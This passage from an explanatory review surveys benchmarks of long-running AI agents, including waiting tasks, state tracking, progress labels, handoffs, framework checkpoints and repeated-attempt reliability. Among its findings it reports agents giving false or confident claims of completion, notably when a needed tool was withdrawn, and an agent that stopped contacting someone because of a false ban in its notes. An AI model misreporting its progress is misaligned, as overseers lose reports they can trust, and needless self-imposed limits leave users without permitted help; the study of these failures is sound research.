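In PM-Bench, time advances only when the agent takes a step, but Microsoft's *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) runs in real time, so the agent has to wait. SentinelBench uses ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a share-trading site, where scripted events occur regardless of what the agent does. The 100 tasks last up to ten minutes by default.

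In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share reaches $520. In 42 others, it also has to act to find the information or respond to it, for example by opening job adverts to check their requirements and applying for the right ones. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting when time runs out. Without these tasks, an agent could pass many of the others by claiming success just before the end. A task's wording also affects what the agent has to remember, since it can recognise "100 likes" from a single look at the page but needs the starting number to recognise "100 more likes".

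*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* tested three models, each with two tools for waiting. With the first tool, the agent sleeps for a set time and then looks at the page again. With the second, the agent states a condition, and a program compares the page with an earlier copy every second and calls the model only when something has changed. The article gives these results for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models.

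| Maximum task length | Waiting method | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Sleep and look again | $1.17 |
| 10 minutes | Wait for a condition | $0.23 |
| 40 minutes | Sleep and look again | $4.65 |
| 40 minutes | Wait for a condition | $0.48 |

The cheaper method, the condition tool, was also more successful. In the 40-minute version, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of the 100 tasks with it, compared with 56 when it used the sleep tool and checked again. In the ten-minute version, success rates across all models and methods ranged from 46% for GPT-4o with the sleep tool to 75% for GPT-5.4 with the condition tool.

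GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up too early when it had only the sleep tool. It passed 70% of the tasks where nothing happened, while every other combination of model and tool passed at least 95%. In the logs, it gave up by submitting the completion form with a message that it had not found what the user wanted. In the payroll case, such an agent might close the ticket on Monday evening because the manager had not replied.

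SentinelBench records how quickly an agent reacts, but a slow agent can still pass because the conditions stay true once they have occurred. An agent that noticed the manager's approval late would pass a test of this kind. The benchmark has no tasks where the opportunity disappears, such as buying a share during a brief dip in its price or acting on an approval before it expires.

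## Do agents keep track of what has been done?

Agents often lose track of what has been done, even when they can see a record of it. In tests from 2026, they relied on results they no longer had, recreated work that already existed and missed changes that other software had made. They occasionally repeated a step that they could see was marked complete.

### Where the workflow state lives

An agent can learn the status of the work from its context, its own notes, or outside records. In the payroll request, the context holds the employee's message and the result of the role lookup for as long as the harness keeps them there. A note might read "asked manager on Monday, waiting". The outside records are the ticket, the approval record and the access list.

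The context is the easiest of these to use, but its limited size also makes it the easiest to lose. Harnesses drop old messages, replace them with summaries or cut long tool results short to save space. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,074 runs on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. In 31% of the runs, the harness had cut text out of a file that the agent was viewing. About half of these cuts were in files the agent later modified.

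Notes carry over from one session to the next, along with any mistakes the agent made when it wrote them. They also go out of date, as the note about waiting for the manager does once she replies.

Outside records are usually the best evidence of what has happened, but the agent has to check them, and people or other software may have changed them since it last did. They also leave things out. An access list may not show a failed attempt to grant access, and the reason for a delay may exist only in the conversation.

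### When an earlier result drops out of view

An agent doesn't need to remember everything. Mehrotra and colleagues define the minimum it must keep as

EIR = log₂ N bits,

where EIR stands for "execution information requirement". To find N, put any two histories in the same group if they call for the same actions from now on, whatever happens next. N is the number of groups.

Suppose the payroll request now depends only on the manager's answer and whether the employee wants to read or edit records. The agent must distinguish three cases: approved for reading, approved for editing, and refused. The level of access doesn't matter after a refusal, so N is 3 and the agent needs log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. No agent, however capable, can be sure of success if its storage holds less than the EIR.

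To see what happens when needed information is missing, the researchers built artificial tasks of 64 steps. At each step of the adding task, the agent added a new number to two specified results from the previous 16 and gave the last four digits of the sum. In the recall task, the agent alternately stored a number and repeated one it had stored earlier. The harness cleared the context at every step and showed only the most recent results, and the agent could not look up the others. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

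| Results kept in view | Recall task | Adding task |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 8.9% |

Half of the steps in the recall task only store a number, which is why its scores stay above 50%. The larger difference is that wrong answers in the adding task carry into later sums, while a wrong answer in the recall task affects nothing else. In one run with 12 results in view, the agent first lacked a number at step 14. It made no arithmetic mistakes, but it went on to give 19 wrong answers because a number was missing and another 26 because the numbers it added were already wrong.

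A further test confirmed that the missing information caused the errors. When the researchers put the missing number back in the recall task, accuracy on the affected steps rose to 100% for all four models tested. Accuracy was 11% with nothing added and 0% with an irrelevant number of the same length.

These tasks show how an error spreads once a value is gone, but not how often an agent would continue without a value it could look up. In 88 other trials, the agent could recover a lost result by reading the earlier results that the lost one depended on. It succeeded in 69, always with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19, it stopped before it had read enough.

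Extra storage doesn't solve the problem if it holds the wrong information. One common rule discards whatever has gone unused for longest. Agents using this rule scored 41% on the adding task, even with room for all 16 results the task could require, compared with 93% when the software kept the latest 16. Storing values under labels instead of in free text also raised accuracy on the recall task by 26 to 33 percentage points for every model.

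Commercial and open-source memory systems gave uneven results. Mem0, which stores facts for agents, scored 99.6% on a recall task and 37% on an adding task. Graphiti scored 100% and 77% on the same tasks. Mehrotra and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these scores, which also depend on how well each model used the system. The results do show that a good score on simple recall is a poor guide to performance on work in which each step builds on earlier ones.

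It is less clear how much this matters in real work. In 3,592 software repairs, tasks that required keeping more information available failed more often, but the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for task difficulty and length.

### Does an agent know how far it has got?

Many harnesses let the model decide when a task is finished. In one telephone-support run, the customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and then signalled that it was done, so the harness stopped the run.

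Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested agents' progress reports by requiring agents in τ²-bench to end each message to the customer with a label for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or complete. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation so far in a fresh copy of the environment and inspecting the records. If the agent hadn't changed anything yet, the program accepted either of the first two labels, because the records are the same at both stages.

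Four of eleven models that ran all the telephone tasks usually left out the label. The table shows how often some of the others chose the correct label.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their replies in a data format that the program could not read. The figures for both models are from after the researchers removed this wrapper. With the wrapper in place, Astra scored zero at every stage, so a harness that relied on the label would have received nothing usable from Astra.

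Most wrong labels given halfway through a task named a stage that the agent had already left. For the five models that did worst at this point, 10% to 18% of the wrong labels marked the task as complete. Three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, did worse once the work was finished, choosing the right label in only 48% to 64% of cases, compared with 74% to 100% while it was under way.

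The models mostly withheld the "complete" label until the customer said something suggesting the problem was solved. Waiting for this confirmation may be reasonable on a support line where only the customer can operate the phone, even if the records already meet the benchmark's conditions.

A wrong label also doesn't prove that the agent is confused about the work. GPT-5.5 completed one task successfully even though it reported in both of its midway labels that it had not yet changed anything. Wang and colleagues examined this further in StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios with fixed points at which the agent had to report. Most models were again less accurate in the middle of the task, mainly because they left out the report or called the next tool instead. Telling them the correct stage closed little of the gap. So, at least in StageIF, the models had more trouble delivering the report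 than working out what it should contain.

Agents' reports could also change for reasons unrelated to progress. When the researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and gave the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, even though the step was still unfinished. In the payroll case, an agent might close the ticket because another team had agreed to grant the access. Wang and colleagues recommend that software check progress reports against the records wherever it can, and the confident false reports in HANDBOOK.md support this advice.

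### Joining work that is already under way

Most benchmarks start each task with tidy records, but a real agent often finds that someone has already done part of the work, or done it wrongly. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains 362 tasks built around such situations. They cover 17 kinds of scenario, which begin with partial, outdated or contradictory records. The agent can type up to 25 commands to manage a task board, calendar, email and files. Programs grade the final state and the side effects.

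In one task, the user says that part of the setup for a software release in Seattle is wrong. The agent must retire an outdated task on the board, then create a corrected one and add a matching calendar event. In another, someone has half-finished the preparations for a release in New York. The board and calendar entries are already right, and the agent must leave them alone, write the missing handover file and email a summary to the manager.

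An agent that always creates what it needs would pass part of the first task but fail the second by making duplicates, while one that never touches existing entries would do the reverse. To pass both, an agent has to check whether the existing entries are right.

Of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict success rate, 45.3%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 35.9%. The models differed more by type of task, as the figures for four of them show.

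| Main ability tested | Kimi K2.5 | o3 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding duplicates | 95% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Passing on information | 72% | 50% | 81% | 59% |
| Filling a gap | 27% | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| Closing a workflow | 38% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Combining several sources | 31% | 26% | 41% | 37% |
| Repairing wrong records | 19% | 34% | 12% | 29% |

Replacing a wrong entry, as in the Seattle task, was the hardest kind of repair. The best model managed it 17.4% of the time, and several never did. Agents typically retired the old task without creating the new one, or created the new one and left the old one in place. Some of these failures may be partly due to the instructions, which require "the correct version" without specifying what it should contain.

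The models differed most in resuming interrupted work, as in the New York task, with success rates from 17% for Kimi K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the agent inspected the existing records before acting. Agents that skipped the inspection tended to create the board and calendar entries a second time. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading through the agents' runs. An experiment that made every model list the existing entries first would show how much of the gap comes from failing to check them and how much from poor judgement afterwards.

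Running more commands did not guarantee better results. On tasks that a reference solution completes in seven commands, Claude Opus 4.6 used about 20 and passed 38% of them, while o3 used about 12 and passed 51%. This comparison is rough because Claude's command counts come from an incomplete set of runs.

### Changes the agent does not see

Checking records before acting isn't enough if other software changes them afterwards. Large companies automate much of their record-keeping, so one update can set off several more. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a copy of ServiceNow, the platform used in WorkArena++, with 55 automated workflows and more than 4,000 smaller rules running in the background.

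The main example involves equipment and security clearance. A user may hold only equipment that her clearance covers, and the agent has to assign her two more items, both of which she is cleared for. The first assignment takes her past three items, which triggers an automation that lowers her clearance. That change triggers a second automation, which removes any equipment above her new level. The agent receives only messages that its assignments succeeded.

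The benchmark includes 50 tasks of this kind, averaging 13 steps each. The researchers ran them twice, once with ordinary tool responses and once with an audit log that listed every changed field with its old and new values. In the table, "within the rules" means the agent reached the goal and nothing broke a stated constraint along the way.

| Model | Goal reached, no log | Within the rules, no log | Goal reached, with log | Within the rules, with log |
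|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With the log, Sonnet completed 15 of the 50 tasks without breaking a rule, up from 2, and Opus completed 7, up from 4. The log helped every model, but the best one still broke a rule or missed the goal in 70% of the tasks. The volume of information may be part of the difficulty, as one sample log contains 88 changes across four tables. Reading the logs also raised Sonnet's average cost per task from $1.79 to $3.60.

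Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents need an internal model of how such systems behave to predict hidden changes before they act. When asked to predict which fields an action would change, the models of late 2025 were right less than 30% of the time. But an agent doesn't have to predict a change it can look up. The test gave agents tools for reading records, so in the clearance example the agent could have checked the user's clearance after the first assignment and before the second. Step 8 of the payroll procedure, which checks that the access works, exists for the same reason.

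### Following a matter for weeks

Agents depend more on notes when work lasts for days, because each session may start with an empty context. In *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents act as personal assistants through eight simulated lives of 60 days each. Each life contains 24 matters that the agent must discover and settle, such as an insurer's claim that a premium is unpaid when the bank has a receipt for it. The agent receives only broad responsibilities, not a list of these matters. It succeeds if it resolves the matter in time, or at least protects a choice that the user would otherwise lose.

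Five of the six systems started a new conversation each day with their saved notes, the conditions they had asked to monitor, and feedback on earlier actions. They could also reopen old records. Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the different software may partly explain its lead. The table gives averages over three runs.

| System | Recognised the problem in time, with evidence | Took an effective step | Succeeded |
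|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 69% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 57% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54% | 41% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50% | 28% | 24% |

Forgetting explains only part of the failures. In about half of them, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. For the five systems that shared a harness, the researchers could also check the model's input at its last chance to act. In 35.5% of the failures they checked, that input still contained the facts.

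Some agents wrote down a guess as an instruction and kept following it. On day 19, Qwen's request for a rent review came back with a message that the evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and wrote a note to retry once it appeared. On day 24, it reported that it was still waiting for that record, which nobody had asked for. An agent in the payroll case could similarly get stuck if it misread an error message and wrote "needs a second approval".

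Others failed to notice that an obstacle had gone. On day 10, Gemini tried to ask about a clash between an inspection and a delivery pickup, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15, a week before the deadline, the contact was available again, but Gemini never asked.

The environment also rejected 106 attempts by agents to repeat an operation it had already accepted as complete. Most involved Gemini, which in one case carried out an action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried to reuse the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13. Of the 69 affected matters, 40 still counted as successes, so the success rate does not show the problem in most of them. Without the environment's check, some of these repeats could have done damage.

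The researchers then restarted some failed runs from a saved point and tried each of several kinds of help three times. Giving Gemini missing facts turned three failures into three successes at two of the three points they tried. At the third, no run clearly succeeded.

When the agent had stalled for other reasons, it received a reminder to consider following up, retrying or taking another permitted approach. In two cases, the reminder led to an effective step in one run out of three. One of these cases then succeeded. In the other, the agent asked its question on the last permitted day and carried out the solution five days late.

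In the last experiment, the researchers gave an older Qwen model a note in which one sentence falsely banned it from contacting someone. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the false note and in all 60 after they corrected it. It also obeyed real bans in every trial. The difference the false sentence made is too large to be chance, but the experiment measured only whether the agent asked, not whether it went on to settle the matter.

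### When another agent takes over

One agent may also take over unfinished work from another, perhaps because a company switches to a cheaper model partway through. The new agent then depends on what the first one hands over. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents continue such work, using the HSC-Bench benchmark. In its 739 tasks, GPT-5 starts the work and one of six other models continues it. The tasks cover decisions made in conversation, orders changed through tools, and progress reports on unfinished coding.

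The researchers varied what the second agent received. A recent transcript contains the last part of the conversation word for word. A structured state lists the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work under separate headings. These two versions and a summary in ordinary prose were all the same length. Only GPT-5.4 was tested with all the versions. The table shows how often it met every requirement of a task, and the average share of requirements it met.

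| What GPT-5.4 received | All requirements met | Average share met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% | 87.3% |
| Recent transcript | 44.7% | 89.7% |
| Structured state | 52.1% | 92.8% |
| Full history | 57.9% | 94.5% |
| The correct state, taken from the answer key | 85.3% | 98.3% |

Even with the full history of what had happened before the handover, GPT-5.4 failed at least one requirement in 42% of the tasks. Giving it the correct state directly removed most of those failures, so the main difficulty was working out the current state from a long history. A real harness could not reproduce the last row, because it includes information from the answer key.

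The case for structured state over a recent transcript is weaker than the table suggests. By the benchmark's own criteria, structured state raised the full-success rate of all six models by 7 to 12 percentage points. But when Li and colleagues also required the agent to report the order's status correctly, only GPT-5.4 still gained, by 6 points, and the other five models did 4 to 10 points worse with structured state than with the transcript. Only one of those losses was clearly larger than chance, but none of the five models still showed a benefit. The best format for a handover seems to depend on which details the next agent must get right.

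The benefit of structured state was clearer in 300 further tasks, where the second agent had to identify the code relevant to a software fault. The structured version kept 93% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while the recent transcript kept 13%. All six models identified the relevant code more accurately with the structured version.

An explicit record of completed work usually prevented repetition, but not always. In 19 order tasks, the handover included a record that the first agent had already updated the delivery address. Six models continued each task from the structured state, and in 2 of the 114 runs the model updated the address again. Repeating an address change does no harm, but a 2% chance of repeating a payment would be serious.

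### When the software repeats a step

Even if the agent keeps perfect track of its work, the harness may repeat a step. Harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of a run's state, so that they can continue after a crash or a wait for approval. If the run sent a payment before it stopped, the harness has to detect that and not send it again.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested whether five widely used agent frameworks keep track of completed steps. Most of the tests replaced the agent's steps with simple programs that used no language model. A separate ledger counted how often each step took effect, with entries standing in for actions such as payments. Because these tests involved no model, any duplicate entry came from the framework.

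The frameworks behaved differently from one another and sometimes from their own documentation:

- **LangGraph** did not repeat a completed step after a pause for human input, but it did after a crash, even though it had saved the step's result.
- **CrewAI** ran completed steps again when it restored a checkpoint, although its documentation promises to resume "without re-running completed work".
- **LlamaIndex Workflows** also repeats some work, but its documentation warns developers to make earlier work safe to run twice.
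- **pydantic-graph**, in the version that Khan tested, could not resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step.

A developer who moved the payroll agent from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate grants without changing the procedure or the model.

LangGraph also had trouble with approvals. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each used the single approval and carried out the approved action in nearly every trial. This could happen if a network fault delivered the manager's reply twice to a service that runs on several machines. In another test, Khan resumed a run from the approval step with a "yes", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph saved the "no" but acted on the earlier "yes".

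Khan wrote an optional add-on that makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts. With the add-on, one process went ahead and the software refused the others. The system that receives the request can also guard against repeats. If every payment request has its own reference number, a bank can recognise and ignore a repeat, whether it comes from the model or from the software around the model.

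## What happens to success as procedures grow longer and are repeated?

Agents succeed less often on longer procedures, but their success rate can fall much less than it would if every step were a separate chance to fail. They can also be inconsistent when they repeat the same task. The best model on the ThinkingBox tasks completed about two thirds of them on an average attempt, but it succeeded in all twenty attempts on fewer than half of them.

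### Multiplying the chances

If a procedure has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the whole procedure is pⁿ.

| Chance per step | 9 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 63% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 93% | 52% | 23% | 0.1% |

An agent that got 95% of steps right would complete the nine-step payroll request less than two thirds of the time.

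An agent may do better on long procedures than the formula predicts if it notices and repairs failed steps, or if it understands a company's systems so well that it gets nearly every step right. But its chance of getting each step right may also fall during a long run, because it has more to keep track of.

Agents' success rate on the AgentEscapeBench puzzles fell steeply as the puzzles grew, but to test the formula, researchers also need to know how often agents succeed at each part on its own.

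### Chains of up to twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured how success changes with both length and repetition. It tests how well agents use APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. The benchmark has 13 simulated systems, called worlds, with 241 single subtasks and 226 chains that link up to 20 subtasks in the same world. Nineteen models attempted every task five times.

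Each task opens with a ticket about a problem. In one, a nightly data transfer has failed because an access token expired. The error message includes where to renew the token. The agent has to renew it, fetch the latest reading, and report the reading's value and reference number.

A run must pass a state check and an answer check. For most tasks, the state check looks in the agent's workspace for a distinctive value that only the correct API call returns, and traces it back to that call. An agent that used an outdated version of the API would get a different number and fail. The answer check compares each field of the agent's final answer with the correct value. An agent also fails if it puts the right number in a sentence instead of the required field.

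In a chain of 20 subtasks, the agent gets a single goal centred on the last subtask, not 20 separate instructions. It has to do whatever earlier work that goal depends on. The program checks the final answer, the final state, and only those earlier results that matter later. Successful runs on chains of 20 typically took 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the chains are shorter in practice than the number of subtasks suggests.

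The table shows the success rates of four models, in per cent.

| Model | Single subtask | Chain of 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.6 | 98.5 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7 | 67.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 43.6 |

Success rates fall mostly between 5 and 10 subtasks and change little after that. Only eleven worlds have chains of 20, so the differences between models at that length could be due to chance.

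Averaged over nineteen models, success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 61% on chains of 20. The 61% includes two worlds whose longest chains no model passed. Wan and colleagues flagged 18 such chains of various lengths, with 95 failed attempts at each. In every one, the program checks intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't mention. A reference solution passes, so the tasks are possible, but it is unclear whether the models failed because the work is hard or because the instruction left out a requirement. Agents stopped to ask a question or report that they were blocked only eight times in the 1,710 runs on these chains.

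Without the two flagged worlds, the average on chains of 20 is 74%. This figure may be slightly too high, because removing tasks that every model failed also removes any that were fair but very hard.

### Why the formula predicts too little success

A 93% success rate on each of twenty independent subtasks would give a 23% success rate for the whole chain. But 93% is an average across models and worlds, and accounting for the differences between them raises the forecast. For example, if one model passes 99% of subtasks and another passes 87%, their average is 93%, but their forecasts for a chain of 20 are 82% and 6%, which average 44%. Wan and colleagues therefore multiplied the rates separately for each model in each world, which gave a forecast of 41%. The observed rate of 74% is still 33 percentage points higher.

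They suggest two explanations. The first is that the forecast requires success on all twenty subtasks, but the program checks only some of them. The second is that success is correlated within a world, so a model that succeeds on the early subtasks tends to succeed on the later ones. They don't measure how much each contributes. Checking every subtask in every chain would help to separate the two effects.

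Wan and colleagues also found that many agents did the work but failed to report it correctly. Of the 219 failed runs on clean chains of 20, 169 (77%) passed every state check and failed only the answer check, because the agent gave a wrong value, left out a field or never formally submitted its answer.

This finding is less general than it looks, because two of the nine clean worlds account for 167 of the 169 runs. Agents passed 4% of runs in one and 18% in the other. In the remaining seven worlds, they passed about 92%, almost the same as on single subtasks. So nearly all of the drop from 93% to 74% comes from wrong answers on two final tasks. The length of the chain may have caused those errors, or the two tasks may be hard to answer in the required form.

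All the researchers work for Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs and so has a commercial interest in how well agents use them. They have published the tasks, the answers and more than 44,000 transcripts, so others can check the results.

### Whole projects

Everyday projects are much longer than these chains. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) presents 32 of them, collected from people with varied backgrounds and rebuilt in a simulated world of 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and later subtasks depend on the agent's earlier decisions, values it has calculated and files it has made.

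The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a fuller one. No model completed a whole project in either harness.

As with HANDBOOK.md, strict scoring partly explains the zero pass rate. Projects have an average of 195 criteria each, so an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 14% of the time. But the low rate on subtasks shows that the agents were not close to finishing.

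Chua also compares agents' performance on some subtasks both inside a project and in isolation, with identical scoring criteria. Agents did substantially worse inside the project. Comparing long tasks with short ones gives weaker evidence that long work is harder, because the tasks usually differ in other ways too. In APIFlow-Bench, for instance, chains of different lengths end in different subtasks.

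The same subtask could be harder within a project than on its own for at least two reasons. An earlier mistake may have spoiled a file or value that the agent now needs, or the agent may have lost track of something in the long history. Checking each result before moving on would help with the first problem, and keeping better records would help with the second.

### Three ways to count repeated attempts

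A company that uses an agent for payroll requests needs it to succeed every time, not just once. Benchmarks measure this by running each task several times and reporting three figures:

- **pass@1** is the average share of single attempts that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

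Two agents with the same pass@1 can be very different. Suppose each makes four attempts at each of four tasks.

| | Successes on each task | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The company could give agent A the two kinds of task it always completes and have its staff do the rest, but it couldn't rely on agent B for any kind of task.

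Researchers can also calculate these figures for a k smaller than the number of attempts. If a task has c successes in N attempts, its contributions to the two averages are

pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, a random pair of attempts has a 95% chance of containing at least one success and a 55% chance of containing two.

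A high pass@k is useful only if the successful attempt can be identified and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer can discard nine bad versions of a program and keep the tenth, but a bank can't do the same with payments, because the nine wrong ones would already have been sent.

### The same business task, twenty times

Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks twenty times. The table shows six of their eighteen models. The last two columns show how many tasks each model passed every time and how many it never passed.

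| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Always | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

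If Claude Opus 5 had the same independent 66.5% chance of passing every attempt at every task, it would pass all twenty attempts on about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰), or fewer than one of the 507. It actually passed all twenty on 241 tasks, so its failures cluster on particular tasks, as agent A's do.

Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It passed 453 tasks at least once but only 38 every time. A demonstration of its best attempt at each task would make it look better than Claude Opus 5.

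GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Astra is more consistent across repeated attempts. It passed 231 tasks on every attempt, while Kimi did so on only 68. Astra also failed 147 tasks on every attempt, though Kimi passed at least 116 of these at least once.

Most of the published pass^20 figures are slightly too high. Li and colleagues estimate them by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task that succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts counts as 36% of a pass instead of zero. This method gives 30.62% for GPT-5.4. Counting only the tasks that succeeded in all 20 attempts gives 25.25%, the figure in Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. The same count gives 7.5% for Qwen.

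The simulated user also words its answers differently on each attempt. The results therefore measure both the agent's own inconsistency and how well it handles small changes in the conversation, though real customers vary far more than the simulated user does.

APIFlow-Bench, which has no simulated user, also shows that models succeed occasionally more often than they succeed reliably. Across the nineteen models, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) ranged only from 85% to 92%, while the share solved in all five (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. For the leading models, pass^5 was only 2 to 4 percentage points below pass@1, so they mostly got the same result on every attempt at a given task. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was 26 points.

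### How the ThinkingBox runs failed

The number of actions doesn't explain which ThinkingBox tasks are hard. Retail and car-insurance tasks need about the same number on average, 4.4 and 4.7, but fourteen models averaged 59% on retail and 33% on insurance. Hotel-booking tasks need 8.8 actions, nearly twice as many as insurance tasks, but the models did better on them, averaging 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that models do best on retail because they are more familiar with standard shop procedures. The retail policy is also the shortest, at 945 words compared with 2,471 for insurance.

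To find out what went wrong, the researchers used fixed rules to classify each failed run from its trace. These are the averages across fourteen models.

| Main sign of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error, unmet condition or failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from | 79.9% |
| A completed change that left the records wrong | 10.3% |
| An incomplete or contradictory ending to the conversation | 7.0% |
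| No attempt at the required change | 2.9% |

For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the first row accounts for more than 96% of failures. However, the rules check for tool problems first, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong change counts only in that row. The presence of a tool error in a failed run also doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

Most failed runs looked complete. In 81% of 79,853 failures by twelve models, the agent made at least one change to the records and ended the conversation normally. In 67% of the failures, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A company that watched only for crashes and error messages at the end of a run would miss about two thirds of these failures. Checking the records would catch more of them, since 78% of the failures left a wrong value in some field and 43% left an extra change that the task did not call for.

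### What a time horizon measures

The same models look much more impressive when measured by time horizon, another common measure of long tasks. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tested models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It isn't how long the model can work by itself. The researchers estimated o3's 50% time horizon at about 110 minutes.

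The horizon has since grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The same GPT-6 Astra failed 42% of its ThinkingBox attempts, although no task there needs more than 19 actions. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. In ThinkingBox, the agent has to follow a company's policy and question a user who volunteers little information. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders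 of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The 50% threshold is also much lower than the success rate a company would accept for payroll requests. As a hypothetical illustration, if an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

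On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. ThinkingBox results show the same clustering.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

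A time horizon also does not account for repetition. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, an agent that handles fifty payroll requests in a day is doing one short task fifty times. If it had an independent 99% chance of getting each request right, it would get all fifty right on only about 61% of days.

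## How much depends on the software around the model?

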